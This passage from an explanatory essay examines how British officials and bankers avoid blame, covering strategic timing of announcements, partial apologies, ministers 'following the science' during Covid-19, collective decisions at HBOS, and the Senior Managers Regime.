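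Governments also seem to time their actions to avoid coverage. In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2018) compared the dates of Israeli attacks in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict with American television news, measuring how crowded the news was by the airtime given to the main stories on other subjects. Israeli attacks were more likely the day before important, predictable events dominated American news. The pattern held for attacks that risked civilian casualties and that the army could easily postpone. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern. Durante and Zhuravskaya argue that the aim was to limit next-day coverage, which tends to carry the most negative emotion.

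Djourelova and Durante (2022) found a similar pattern in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, a study of about four decades of executive orders, the directives that American presidents issue without a vote in Congress. Presidents were more likely to sign them just before days when other big stories filled the news, but only when the opposing party controlled at least part of Congress and could be expected to object. The effect came mainly from orders likely to attract bad publicity. It appeared only with news the White House could have predicted, which makes coincidence a less plausible explanation.

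Moore was caught partly because she was reacting to an event nobody had foreseen. A government that knows the date of a big sporting final can quietly plan around it weeks ahead, and later say that it had always intended to publish that day. To use the event, Moore had to tell colleagues what she wanted within the hour, and some of them disliked her.

These studies of governments examine when officials act, but not whether the public or a parliament blames them less a year later. A low-key release reduces attention on the day but may not reduce accountability later, because courts, auditors and parliamentary committees can work from documents long after newspapers stop covering a story. They need a reason to look, though, and press coverage often provides it. A release on a busy day should therefore protect officials best when nobody has a strong interest in returning to the subject.

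Councillors' pay was back in the news in July 2002, when council workers were about to strike over a 3 per cent pay offer. Their union publicised research showing that some senior councillors' income from their councils had risen by up to 148 per cent. Clement (2002), in *Council staff strike over Jo Moore's 'bad news'*, presented these rises as the news that Moore had wanted to hide. Although the press release of 12 September had not mentioned the idea of salaries for councillors, John Edmonds, the union's leader, said it was "no wonder" that ministers had gone to such lengths to stop the news from leaking out. Because of the email, he could allege a cover-up as well as complain about local government allowances.

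### The parts of an apology

In a full apology, the person names the act, accepts responsibility for it, expresses regret, and offers to make amends to those affected. A statement can sound contrite while leaving out whichever of these would damage its author most.

Byers made a half-apology in the Commons on 26 February 2002. Two days earlier he had told the television interviewer Jonathan Dimbleby that he had "absolutely nothing to do with" Sixsmith's departure, a remark that May read out to MPs. In fact he had agreed with Mottram that Sixsmith should go, and had told Mottram that Sixsmith should not get another government job. Byers now said that "if my answers on the programme gave the impression" that he had not expressed a view, this was "obviously something that I regret".

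Byers expressed regret only for the impression viewers might have formed, using the word "if", and did not name what he had done. Instead of accepting responsibility, he went straight on to defend his answer, saying it was true that he had not been personally involved in the negotiations. He came closest to a full apology when he corrected the record by telling MPs what he had said to Mottram. He then added that he was making his views of Sixsmith clear "with some regret". This regret was unconditional, but it was for having to reveal his views rather than for having concealed them.

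The department's agreed statement of 7 May left out a different part of an apology, the acceptance of blame. The department acknowledged announcing a resignation that had not happened and expressed regret, and the settlement provided repair. But it insisted that it had acted "in good faith" on "an incorrect understanding", and referred to "these unfortunate events, for which no blame is being apportioned". Wright paraphrased this for MPs as "No one is responsible for anything. It was all terribly unfortunate", and his committee took the title of its report on the affair, *These Unfortunate Events* (2002), from the statement.

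Two days after the agreed statement, Byers stopped expressing even conditional regret. He said that he had based everything he told the House on the information available to him, and that there was "no conduct for which I should apologise", according to Hansard (2002).

### Testing apologies and excuses

The legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt tested how much the missing parts matter in *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003). She asked 145 people to imagine being knocked down and injured by a cyclist who then offered to cover their losses. In one version the cyclist did not apologise. In another the cyclist gave a partial apology, saying sorry that the pedestrian was hurt and hoping for a quick recovery. The full apology in the third version added that the accident was entirely the cyclist's fault.

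| Cyclist's response | Would definitely or probably accept the offer |
|---|---|
| No apology | 52% |
| Partial apology | 35% |
| Full apology | 73% |

Accepting responsibility made the full apology more effective than the partial one. The partial apology did worse than no apology, but each group had only about fifty people, so that gap is uncertain. Many people who received the partial apology were unsure what to do. Admitting fault made it easier to settle out of court in this experiment, although lawyers often advise clients against it because a court might hold the admission against them.

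By Robbennolt's definition, Moore gave a full apology twice, and it did not work. One reason may be that the cyclist in Robbennolt's study offered compensation in every version, while Moore offered none and her critics would accept only her resignation. She was also speaking to a camera instead of to the people she had hurt, and many of her listeners were political opponents, who had nothing to gain from forgiving her.

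Officials who do not want to apologise can offer an excuse or a justification instead. The political scientist Kathleen McGraw tested both in *Managing Blame* (1991) and in earlier work, using fictional politicians who had to explain unpopular decisions. An explanation helped a politician only if people found it satisfactory, and they were generally more satisfied by justifications than by excuses. They responded well to appeals to fairness or conscience and badly to attempts to spread responsibility. Byers relied mainly on an excuse that spread responsibility, saying that Mottram had told him Sixsmith had agreed to resign. The excuse seems to have been accurate, because Mottram's own statement supported it, but it did little for Byers's reputation.

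Miller and Reeves reported in the *Journal of Public Policy* that leaders who claimed blame in a crisis kept more public support than leaders who deflected it. In their experiments, which used both invented and real cases, people who read that a leader had accepted responsibility viewed that person's leadership more favourably. Hood and his co-authors similarly found that press criticism eased after leaders personally admitted responsibility. Miller and Reeves add that leaders would still do better to avoid the crisis.

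Few ministers claim blame, even though invented leaders in experiments can win approval by doing so. Ministers may misjudge the public, or they may worry about consequences that the experiments don't measure, such as losing their jobs. Byers told the Commons in May that a minister who knowingly misled the House should resign, so by his own rule he would have had to resign if he had admitted doing so.

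## Expert advice as cover: "following the science" in Britain's Covid-19 response

When MPs pressed Stephen Byers in 2002, he said he had relied on the information available to him. British ministers made a similar claim in the spring of 2020, before anyone had accused them of anything. They repeatedly told the public that they were "following the science", as if scientists had already settled when to close schools and order people to stay at home.

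Heather Hallett, a former judge, chaired the public inquiry into the pandemic and published its report on political decision-making on 20 November 2025. According to the report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), some version of the phrase "following the science" came up at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. For most of that time, the public could read very little of that science.

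### A committee that decided nothing

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser convenes it in a crisis and picks scientists with relevant expertise. Patrick Vallance, who held the post in 2020, called the first Covid-19 meeting on 22 January and chaired the group with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Over the next two years SAGE met 105 times and more than 350 scientists contributed, most of them unpaid.

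The scientists debated the evidence while officials from the Treasury, Downing Street and other departments observed. A secretariat wrote minutes recording the group's consensus and circulated them across government once Vallance and Whitty had approved them. The two men also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person. They were careful not to report ministers' discussions back to SAGE, which protected the scientists from political pressure but left them unsure what had happened to their work. James Rubin, who chaired the group's behavioural scientists, told the inquiry that their advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

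SAGE could not order any measures, and it did not consider their economic costs. According to one submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), SAGE's role was to advise ministers, not to tell them what to do, and the phrase "following the science" was "unhelpful" if it obscured that difference.

Ministers could plausibly blame Derek Lewis for running prisons badly or Ofqual for calculating grades badly, because those were their jobs. SAGE had no services to run and ministers had given it no formal responsibility, but they suggested otherwise by saying they were "following the science".

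### What the phrase left out

Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, told the inquiry that ministers had used the phrase "following the science" as a "shield" for unpalatable decisions, and that it was "very damaging" because it undermined their accountability. Vallance, who stood beside ministers at many of the press conferences, thought they had wanted to "slightly hide behind this at times". *Decision making in a crisis* (Nickson, Thomas and Mullens-Burgess, 2020), which Thomas had co-written before giving evidence, found that the early response suffered from poor use of evidence and a lack of clarity about who was responsible for what.

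The staging of the press conferences reinforced the message. Angela McLean, another senior government scientist, pointed out that scientists appeared alongside the politicians but nobody represented the other kinds of evidence. Viewers saw little sign that ministers were also weighing jobs, schooling and what the police could enforce, that scientists disagreed, or that the advice might change the following week.

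Johnson told the inquiry that he had seen the limits of the phrase after talking to Whitty on 28 February, before the first of those 30 press conferences. His reason was that only elected politicians could settle the moral and political dilemmas.

That doesn't prove he was trying to avoid blame. Vallance thought the phrase was probably meant to show that the government was listening to evidence. Arlene Foster, then Northern Ireland's first minister, called following the science "something of a comfort blanket for society in general", and a frightened public may well have wanted to hear it. But politicians couldSpeak differently, as Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, did on 23 April when she told viewers that the science would never be exact and that her government would also have to make careful judgements.

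### The lockdown of March 2020

Until mid-March, policy closely matched the scientific advice. On 13 March, SAGE was unanimous that trying to suppress the virus completely would lead to a second peak. On 16 March, with new data, including on intensive-care capacity, it changed its advice and called for further social distancing as soon as possible. The government introduced advisory restrictions that day, and Johnson announced a compulsory lockdown on 23 March.

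The government's claim to be following the science was largely true of early March, but it was a weak defence. Vallance later said the scientists had been "wrong" about controlling the wave in that period, BBC News reported.

The advice ministers were following also depended on what the scientists thought ministers wanted to know and, in at least some cases, what they guessed ministers would accept. The government had not told the scientists clearly what it was trying to achieve or which measures it had ruled out. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said his group had been slow to examine lockdowns in detail because "it was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable".

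Another argument at the time was that people would tire of restrictions if they began too early, an idea known as "behavioural fatigue". Hallett uses it as an example of advice that lacked accountability. SAGE, the Cabinet Office and Downing Street all had behavioural scientists, and the teams did not work well together. This is the problem of many hands again, with the added difficulty that everyone involved was an expert.

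Hallett did not let ministers blame their advisers for the result. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) says the UK's four governments had "clear and compelling advice" to lock down on 23 March, but that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what they had done and failed to do. Radio Royal's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of Covid pandemic threat* gives the report's best-known figure, a modelling estimate that locking down a week earlier would have meant 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave.

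Locking down a week earlier would have meant acting on 16 March, the day SAGE changed its advice. To save those lives, ministers would have had to act within hours of the new advice and probably go further than it recommended. The estimate also comes from a model, and Hallett warns in her own report that models handle changes in people's behaviour badly. It is good evidence that delay increased deaths, but weaker evidence that ministers ignored their scientists.

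Nobody outside government could check any of this at the time. SAGE's first papers came out on 20 March and a second batch on 30 March, but the minutes did not appear until 29 May, 67 days after Johnson announced the lockdown. Vallance said minutes were normally held back until a crisis was over. The Cabinet Office made the decision on publication, and Vallance started the process that led to the minutes' release. By then David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, mainly because of the secrecy around the official one.

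According to BBC News, Dominic Cummings, Johnson's senior adviser in 2020, responded to the inquiry's report by blaming the experts for their early advice against serious restrictions. The minutes support his account up to 16 March, but not for the following week.

### The short lockdown that ministers did not order

By September infections were rising again, and SAGE discussed a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown meant to bring cases down quickly. The Independent reported that it would last two weeks. By then SAGE was supposed to publish the minutes of each meeting within two weeks, unless ministers were still considering the subject or there was a risk to national security.

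| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September | SAGE says that a package of measures is needed to stop infections growing |
| 20 September | Johnson meets scientists who favour tougher restrictions and others who oppose them |
| 21 September | SAGE puts a circuit-breaker on a shortlist of measures to consider introducing at once |
| 24 September | SAGE reports that infections are still rising in all age groups |
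| 12 October | Johnson announces three tiers of local restrictions, and the minutes of 21 September appear hours later |
| 30 October | The minutes of 17 September appear |
| 5 November | A four-week national lockdown begins in England |

On 21 September, SAGE considered how well various restrictions would work and what harm they would do. *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) records that infections might be doubling every seven days, that single measures were unlikely to reverse the rise, and that a package was necessary. The circuit-breaker came first on the list, followed by advice to work from home. Civil Service World's *Ministers accused of 'ignoring own advisers' after rejecting SAGE call* quotes the warning that "not acting now" would lead to a very large epidemic with "catastrophic consequences". It also notes that SAGE said the government "should consider" a short lockdown, leaving the decision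 to ministers as it was supposed to.

Ministers then brought in economic arguments. A briefing paper for the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, advised him to "push back strongly" when a cabinet committee discussed the circuit-breaker. The paper also used the word "catastrophic", this time about the lockdown, but it did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one. The Treasury did not think this could be modelled. In October, Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

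It is hard to establish what persuaded Johnson. McLean, who attended the meeting on 20 September, told the inquiry that she did not remember him "saying anything" in response to the advice, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*. The Independent quotes Hallett's finding that he "repeatedly changed his mind" during September and October, and that his "oscillation enabled the virus to continue spreading at pace". The lockdown began 45 days after SAGE had proposed a shorter one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that a circuit-breaker might have shortened the November lockdown or made it unnecessary. This is uncertain because infections could have climbed again as soon as the two weeks were up.

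The minutes of the 21 September meeting came out after three weeks instead of two. If infections had been doubling every seven days, they would have grown eightfold over those three weeks. Releasing the minutes a few hours after a major announcement resembles the tactic Jo Moore had recommended, but here it had the opposite effect, because reporters had the prime minister's plan and the scientists' stronger advice on the same day and could compare them.

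Ministers could no longer say that they were following the science. BBC News' *Covid* reported that Robert Jenrick, the communities secretary, instead said the government had taken "robust action" that "balanced" the effect on the economy. In Austin's terms, this was a justification rather than an excuse. It was also a more accurate account of how ministers make decisions. But because they had spent the spring telling people that they followed the science, a legitimate choice to depart from the advice looked like a broken promise.

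At the end of October the government again turned to the scientists for support, using draft worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown. These showed how bad things could get if nobody did anything, but many people took them for forecasts. When deaths did not reach those levels, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for getting it wrong.

### The case for ministers

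Ministers who overrule scientists in an epidemic risk blame if they are wrong, and in early 2020 few had any basis for overruling them. Many lacked confidence with technical material. Vallance wrote in his diary that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled" at one meeting and could not grasp doubling times at another. It was sensible for such a government to rely on advisers, but Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, insisted that this did not make the advisers responsible for the decisions. He said that scientists offered information, which politicians considered before deciding.

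In September ministers also had reasons for doubt. SAGE's minutes recorded the central view of a large group, but some qualified people disagreed, and Johnson had made a point of hearing from them. When the scientific papers came out, one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies scientists' comments to journalists, said it was very difficult to tell how strong the evidence was for each measure. The same expert said the circuit-breaker needed more thought, because a short lockdown would certainly have some effect but perhaps not a lasting one. SAGE had not tried to work out whether the benefits were worth the lost jobs, a necessary judgment that properly belonged to elected politicians.

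This defends ministers' right to say no, but not the weeks of indecision or the Treasury's half-finished analysis. It also doesn't justify the phrase "following the science", which left out Swann's point that advisers advise and politicians decide.

A better argument for consulting experts visibly is that their advice, if written down, can later be used as evidence against a minister, even one who used them to deflect blame during the crisis. Because SAGE met on known dates and kept minutes, Hallett could establish what the government had heard and when. If Johnson had taken informal advice from friends, she would have found it much harder to show that he had delayed.

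### Scientists as targets

The advisers had reason to feel blamed for other people's decisions. In June 2021 two men harassed and assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he needed close police protection for nine months. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of his deputies, told the inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats, and that the police had asked the family to leave home for a few days. Julia Gog, a Cambridge mathematician, received abuse from people who "clearly regarded scientists as 'fair game'".

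Hallett wrote that the phrase "following the science" "might have contributed" to the abuse of advisers, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim. The Scottish government used the phrase less often, but Devi Sridhar, who advised it without pay, also received death threats. Appearing on television to explain unpopular rules may have been enough to provoke abuse. Sridhar said she did not know whether she would do the job again, so the abuse could leave the next government with fewer people willing to advise it.

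The experiments on delegation are an imperfect guide to whether citing experts reduces the blame politicians receive, because SAGE neither made the decisions nor carried them out. The study of judges advised by an algorithm is more similar, but people may respond differently to advice from a respected scientist than to advice from an algorithm. If listeners dislike attempts to spread responsibility, as Kathleen McGraw found, citing experts should work badly once they recognise it as such an attempt.

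### Advice that can be checked later

A committee of MPs judging a decision afterwards needs to know what the experts were asked. Ministers' questions to SAGE were sometimes vague and sometimes far too detailed, and several scientists said they had to rewrite them before they could begin. Public Health Wales has no full record of the advice it gave in the first months, and the Welsh government did not begin requesting formal advice notes until October 2020. If the question had been published with the answer, readers could have seen that SAGE had assessed the circuit-breaker's effect on the virus but not its cost.

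Dated minutes matter because many arguments about blame are about who knew what on which day. They are most useful while a decision can still be changed. Northern Ireland's advisory group never published its minutes, and ministers there did not see them either. The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, has since told its staff that SAGE's minutes and papers should be published as soon as is practical from the start of future emergencies. Whitty supports publication but worries about including scientists' names.

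The scientists disagreed about how to record dissent. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist, thought that SAGE put too much weight on consensus, and that giving a single view narrowed ministers' choices. Van-Tam replied that a prime minister faced with several opinions would ask which expert to listen to and end up with one person's view. Hallett largely sided with Van-Tam, but wanted the minutes to show how confident the group was and explain the main uncertainties, which SAGE had done only occasionally. This would have taken little effort, and would have made it harder for ministers to talk about "the science" as if it were a single view.

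Ministers' reasons for departing from advice are the hardest part of the record to obtain. Hallett recommended that in a national emergency governments routinely publish technical advice on economic and social questions as well as scientific ones, along with the minutes of expert groups, unless there is a good reason not to. Under that rule, the public might have seen the Treasury's case against the circuit-breaker and noticed what it left out. The recommendation does not require ministers to say why they rejected advice, although Hallett also urged governments to explain more fully what had influenced them. If ministers had published a page of reasons in late September 2020, MPs could have debated the circuit-breaker while there was still time to try it.

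## Collective decisions in British banks and the law that named individuals

A company's board decides as a group, so when a decision goes wrong, each director can say that the others made it too. Senior British bankers often gave this defence after the 2008 financial crisis. The cost to taxpayers of rescuing the banks peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country.

In 2012 Parliament appointed the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of ten MPs and peers that included the Archbishop of Canterbury, to find out what had gone wrong with standards in banking. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that senior bankers had escaped responsibility in two ways. Their main excuse was that they had not known what was happening. Where they plainly had known, they said that everyone had been party to the decision, so no individual could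 be blamed. The Commission called this "the Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which a group of passengers commits the murder together.

The Commission thought the ignorance "was not always accidental", because executives knew nobody would punish them for what they could not see. That accusation about motive is as hard to prove of bankers as of ministers. The failure of HBOS, the best documented, suggests that directors can get much the same protection without planning it.

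### The committees at HBOS

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS. Its lending on commercial property grew from about £21 billion that year to more than £60 billion at the end of 2007, and it relied heavily on money borrowed from financial markets. HBOS failed in October 2008 when that funding dried up. Andrew Tyrie, the Commission's chairman, said in a statement published by UK Parliament (2013) that the losses in three of its divisions would have made it insolvent anyway.

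The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated HBOS at the time. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) replaced it in 2013. Their report, *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), describes in detail who did what. The board had about fifteen members, including the heads of the main divisions. An executive committee was supposed only to advise the chief executive, but Andy Hornby, who took that job in 2006, agreed that he and the division heads used it to run the group. An audit committee oversaw risk control, and each of the five divisions had its own risk control committee.

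Few of the outside directors meant to check HBOS's executives knew much about banking. Sir Ron Garrick, whose career had been in engineering, chaired the risk control committee for Corporate, the division that lent to companies. He said he had known about banking "only in terms of companies borrowing and arranging overdraft facilities". Sir Charles Dunstone of Carphone Warehouse, who chaired the Retail committee, agreed that someone else on the board would have had to provide an informed view of the risk controls. HBOS also set up a committee to examine risks across the whole group, but it met only once, in January 2005.

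Board meetings usually lasted two to three hours and covered nine to sixteen items, which left about eight to twenty minutes for each. Directors often settled a proposal beforehand in one-to-one conversations, and if they could not agree, it came off the agenda. The FCA and PRA saw a risk that this stifled debate, because directors would not have heard each other's doubts. The minutes mostly summarised the papers, which made it hard to find out later who had challenged what.

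People at each level could blame those at another. The group's business plan was largely the sum of the divisions' plans, "an exercise in arithmetic" according to Benny Higgins, who ran Retail, so the board could say that the strategy came from below. But when the Commission asked Peter Cummings, the head of Corporate, whether his superiors had pushed him towards unsafe targets or had merely set a budget in the normal way, he said it was "a bit of both". Lord Stevenson, the chairman, stressed to investigators that he was non-executive and did not make decisions for the firm, although in 2007 he had told the FSA that he was "part-time (but not non-executive)".

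None of this shows that anyone designed the committees to avoid blame. They were much like those of other large banks, and the accountants PwC had endorsed the system for managing risk in 2004. Garrick called the board by far the best he had ever sat on. In its separate report on HBOS, quoted by the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2013), the Commission called the board "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose". If the directors were deluding themselves, they presumably trusted the committees rather than using them to avoid blame. Regulators had the same difficulty identifying who was responsible, whatever the directors intended.

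### A vote that nobody decided

Suppose five directors vote on a £200 million loan to a property developer, and three votes are enough to approve it. All five vote yes, and the developer goes bankrupt. Each director can truthfully say that the loan would have passed four to one without their support. If people are responsible only for what would not have happened without them, nobody is responsible for the loan. This is an extreme form of the problem of many hands.

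If the vote had been three to two, any of the three supporters could have stopped the loan by changing sides. A unanimous decision therefore protects its supporters from blame better than a narrow one does. This gives a nervous director a reason to join the majority and a chairman a reason to seek consensus before the meeting.

A director can also work this out in advance. If each of the other four has a 90 per cent chance of voting yes, independently of the rest, the director's own vote decides the outcome only if exactly two of them vote yes. The probability of that is 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or about 5 per cent. A director who has doubts might decide that a 1-in-20 chance of changing the outcome is not worth a quarrel with the chairman.

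But directors can speak as well as vote. Suppose that the other four all intend to vote yes, and that a well-argued objection has a 30 per cent chance of changing each one's mind. The loan fails if at least two of them switch, because that makes three votes out of five against it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³, or about 35 per cent, whereas a silent vote against the loan would have had no effect. The percentages are invented, and in a real meeting one director's change of mind would probably make others more likely to switch. HBOS habitually consulted directors one at a time, which gave an objector no meeting in which to persuade the others.

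A director has a duty to object to a bad decision even if the objection is unlikely to change it. Someone who approves a loan without reading the paper has done the job badly, even if the other directors would have approved it anyway. A director can fairly blame the staff who wrote the paper if they hid the danger and the director asked sensible questions, but not if the danger was in the paper. HBOS's board regularly received a growing list of very large loans to companies with weak credit ratings, while Cummings assured it that Corporate's lending was of good quality. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that the board challenged him, which it should have done even though a challenge might not have saved HBOS.

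### One banker punished

The FSA's policy was to discipline individuals only where it had evidence of "personal culpability". That test works better for a trader who falsifies a record than for a board that approves a reckless plan. The FSA investigated only one of HBOS's former senior managers.

| Person | Position at HBOS | Penalty from regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Stevenson | Chairman, 2001–2009 | None |
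| James Crosby | Chief executive, 2001–2006 | None |
| Andy Hornby | Chief executive, 2006–2009 | None |
| Anthony Hobson | Chairman of the audit committee | None |
| Sir Ron Garrick | Deputy chairman; chaired Corporate's risk control committee | None |
| Colin Matthew | Head of International, and of Treasury from 2007 | None |
| Peter Cummings | Head of Corporate, 2006–2009 | £500,000 fine and a partial ban |

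In *Report into the FSA's enforcement actions following the failure of HBOS*, the barrister Andrew Green (2015) thought the FSA had been right to investigate Cummings but unreasonable to investigate no one else. By early 2009 the FSA knew the bank's problems extended well beyond his division. In March 2010 it considered investigating Hornby but decided against it, although it believed the legal threshold had been met. A former senior FSA official told Green that "the people most culpable were let off", meaning Hornby and Stevenson.

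Green made allowances for the FSA. The crisis had severely overstretched its staff, and they considered cases against senior managers extremely hard to win. He accepted that it was difficult to hold one person responsible for a strategy that a group had settled over several years. But the official who led the Cummings investigation said that his team checked it had a reasonable prospect of success before it investigated anybody. This caution favours people who decide in groups, because it usually takes an investigation to find out what each of them did. Even the case against Cummings was shaky, and the FSA's disciplinary committee withdrew its decision when he threatened to challenge it in court. The FSA later settled.

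According to The Irish Times' *MPs urge executive bans for HBOS failure*, the Commission had put primary responsibility on Stevenson, Crosby and Hornby. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he disputed nothing material in Green's report, and in 2016 the two regulators opened new investigations. The legal deadline for fines had passed by then, so they could only consider bans. They gathered more than two million documents, and in August 2022 the FCA announced that neither regulator would take action. City A.M. reported that Crosby and Hornby would face no regulatory consequences. The Bank of England's *Cost of the investigations into HBOS Senior Managers* (2022) put the total at about £7.2 million, more than fourteen times Cummings's fine.

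Some of those who escaped action by the regulators suffered in other ways. Crosby gave up his knighthood in 2013, two months after the Commission's report on HBOS.

### Putting names to responsibilities

The Commission wanted each bank to name the person responsible for each important part of its work before anything went wrong. The old rules had required the FSA to approve people for senior posts, but the Commission thought they gave a "largely illusory impression" of control because they assigned no one meaningful responsibilities. Parliament passed a law in 2013 to replace them, and the Senior Managers Regime applied to banks from March 2016.

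Regulators publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as managing the bank's capital and funding, and the bank must give each one to a senior manager. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they answer for. The bank also keeps a responsibility map, which shows how duties are divided among the managers and who reports to whom, so that a regulator can spot any duty that nobody holds.

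The Commission intended the named person to remain responsible even after delegating the work or putting the decision to a committee. A board can still approve a loan unanimously, but the executive in charge of lending cannot use the vote as an excuse.

HBOS had documents of this kind too. Its board manual said that the chief executive was responsible for the overall system of control, and it clearly described the committees' duties. Responsibilities were less clear further down. HBOS had split the work of the committee overseeing its assets and debts between the finance director and the risk director, and an internal review in 2006 reported confusion among staff about "who does what and why". With a responsibility map, HBOS would have had to choose between the two directors. But the map would not have improved Garrick's knowledge of corporate banking, and it would have been of little use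 without a penalty for the person named on it.

The penalty depends on what the manager did, so regulators do not have to work out whose vote decided the matter. They can act if the bank broke a rule in an area for which the manager was responsible, and the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A finance director may well have done enough by warning the board that the bank was borrowing too much from the markets and proposing a remedy, even if the board rejected it. Assuming that the risk director was watching the borrowing would probably not be enough.

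### The burden of proof

The Commission had proposed a tougher rule, under which the responsible manager could be punished once regulators had won a case against the bank, unless the manager showed that they had taken all reasonable steps. The 2013 law included this reversal of the burden of proof, but Parliament replaced it in 2016 before regulators had used it, and regulators now have to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

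The Treasury was extending the regime from banks to the rest of the financial industry, and argued that reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate for the many small firms involved. Bankers and their lawyers had also objected that the reversal presumed people guilty and would discourage good candidates from taking senior jobs. Opponents of the decision to drop it accused the government of giving in to the banks.

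The burden of proof matters most when the records are poor. Minutes as thin as those of HBOS make the regulator's case harder under the present law, whereas under the Commission's version they would have hurt a manager who claimed to have raised concerns. But the Commission's version would also have given managers a strong reason to document their innocence, whether or not the documents helped the bank.

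### The penalties so far

Regulators have penalised only a handful of senior bankers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague he had recruited. He kept his job. In 2023 the FCA fined him again and banned him from senior posts because he had approved a letter from Barclays that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million. These cases concerned Staley's own conduct, so he might also have been penalised under the FSA's old test of personal culpability.

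The case of Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, is closer to what the Commission had in mind. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out. A supplier had built the system and the board had approved the move, so others could also have been blamed. In 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier properly. He had relied partly on the supplier's assurances that it was ready, and the PRA held that he should have checked further. The directors who had approved the move received no fines. As at HBOS, the only person punished ranked below the chief executive, but this time the regulators could explain why he was responsible.

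Defenders of the regime say that penalties are rare because managers who know exactly what they answer for take more care, which leaves less to punish. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, a large majority of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator and were unlikely to say that behaviour had not improved.

Critics reply that regulators are still reluctant to take on cases they might lose. Green documented that reluctance at the FSA, and the fruitless six-year investigation of HBOS's managers must have strengthened it. But that investigation applied the old rules to old events, so it is weak evidence of how a case would go when regulators have responsibility maps. The number of penalties cannot settle the argument, because it would be small under either explanation. Another failure on the scale of HBOS would be a better test, but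 none has yet happened under the regime.

### Cutting the paperwork

In July 2025 the government proposed to simplify the regime as part of a plan for economic growth. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government and the regulators aim to halve the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability "robust", though they have set no numerical target for accountability.

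Firms complained most about certification, the part of the regime that covers staff below the senior managers. Every year a firm must confirm that each of these people is fit for the job. Large firms reported thousands of assessments that took up managers' time without clear benefit, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. The government intends to take certification out of the law and let regulators design something lighter. Regulators would also gain the power to let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval, though those managers' duties would stay the same.

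Many of the 58 responses to the consultation came from firms that the regime regulates, which naturally noticed its costs more than the misconduct it may have prevented. A minority warned that the changes could weaken individual accountability, and some thought that too few senior posts would leave gaps in responsibility. The complaint about certification is still convincing, because a bank can stop issuing thousands of annual certificates without making it any less clear who is in charge of its lending.

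The changes to statements of responsibilities carry more risk. The government plans to repeal the detailed legal requirements for them and let the regulators set their own. In *PS26/6* (2026), the FCA has already changed its rules on these statements, responsibility maps and prescribed responsibilities, with most of the changes taking effect on 24 April 2026. Further cuts depend on new legislation, according to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), and the consultancy Forvis Mazars (2026) reports that the government announced a bill for them in May.

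A broader objection is that personal liability leads to defensive paperwork. A manager who may have to account for their "reasonable steps" can commission a legal opinion, copy in the compliance department and ask every subordinate for a signed assurance. This is a policy strategy in Hood's sense, and it can push responsibility down to people with less power to prevent the harm. The Commission had criticised banks for this kind of box-ticking before the regime existed, so abolishing the regime would not end it. Abarca's fine suggests that regulators would do better to refuse to count an assurance as a reasonable step unless the manager had checked whether it was true.

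## Regulatory approval as a shield: medical devices, drugs and pesticides

In the United States, a federal agency's approval of a heart catheter or a weedkiller's label may end an injured customer's lawsuit, even if the product was dangerous. This approval is a stronger assurance than one from a supplier because it comes from the regulator itself. The regulator that fined Carlos Abarca would not accept a supplier's assurance in place of his own checks.

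### What a lawsuit makes a company do

A claim for damages is one of the few ways a private person can make a company account for a past decision. The claimant alleges that the company sold a defective product or failed to warn of a danger. Unless a judge dismisses the claim early, it moves to what American lawyers call discovery, when each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its witnesses under oath. If the two sides don't settle, a jury or judge decides whether the company was at fault and can order it to pay. The process therefore has every element of Bovens's definition of accountability: an explanation, questions, a judgement and consequences.

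Through discovery, claimants can force the other side to disclose documents, a power that MPs lacked in 1995, when Ann Widdecombe refused to list the submissions ministers had received about prisons. Lawyers for people who blamed their cancer on Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup used discovery to obtain the company's emails. A brief by the Center for Food Safety (2026), a campaign group, cites March 2017 press reports that those emails and other unsealed documents showed the company defending glyphosate, Roundup's main ingredient. In late 2025 a toxicology journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, partly because court documents suggested that Monsanto employees had helped to write it without credit.

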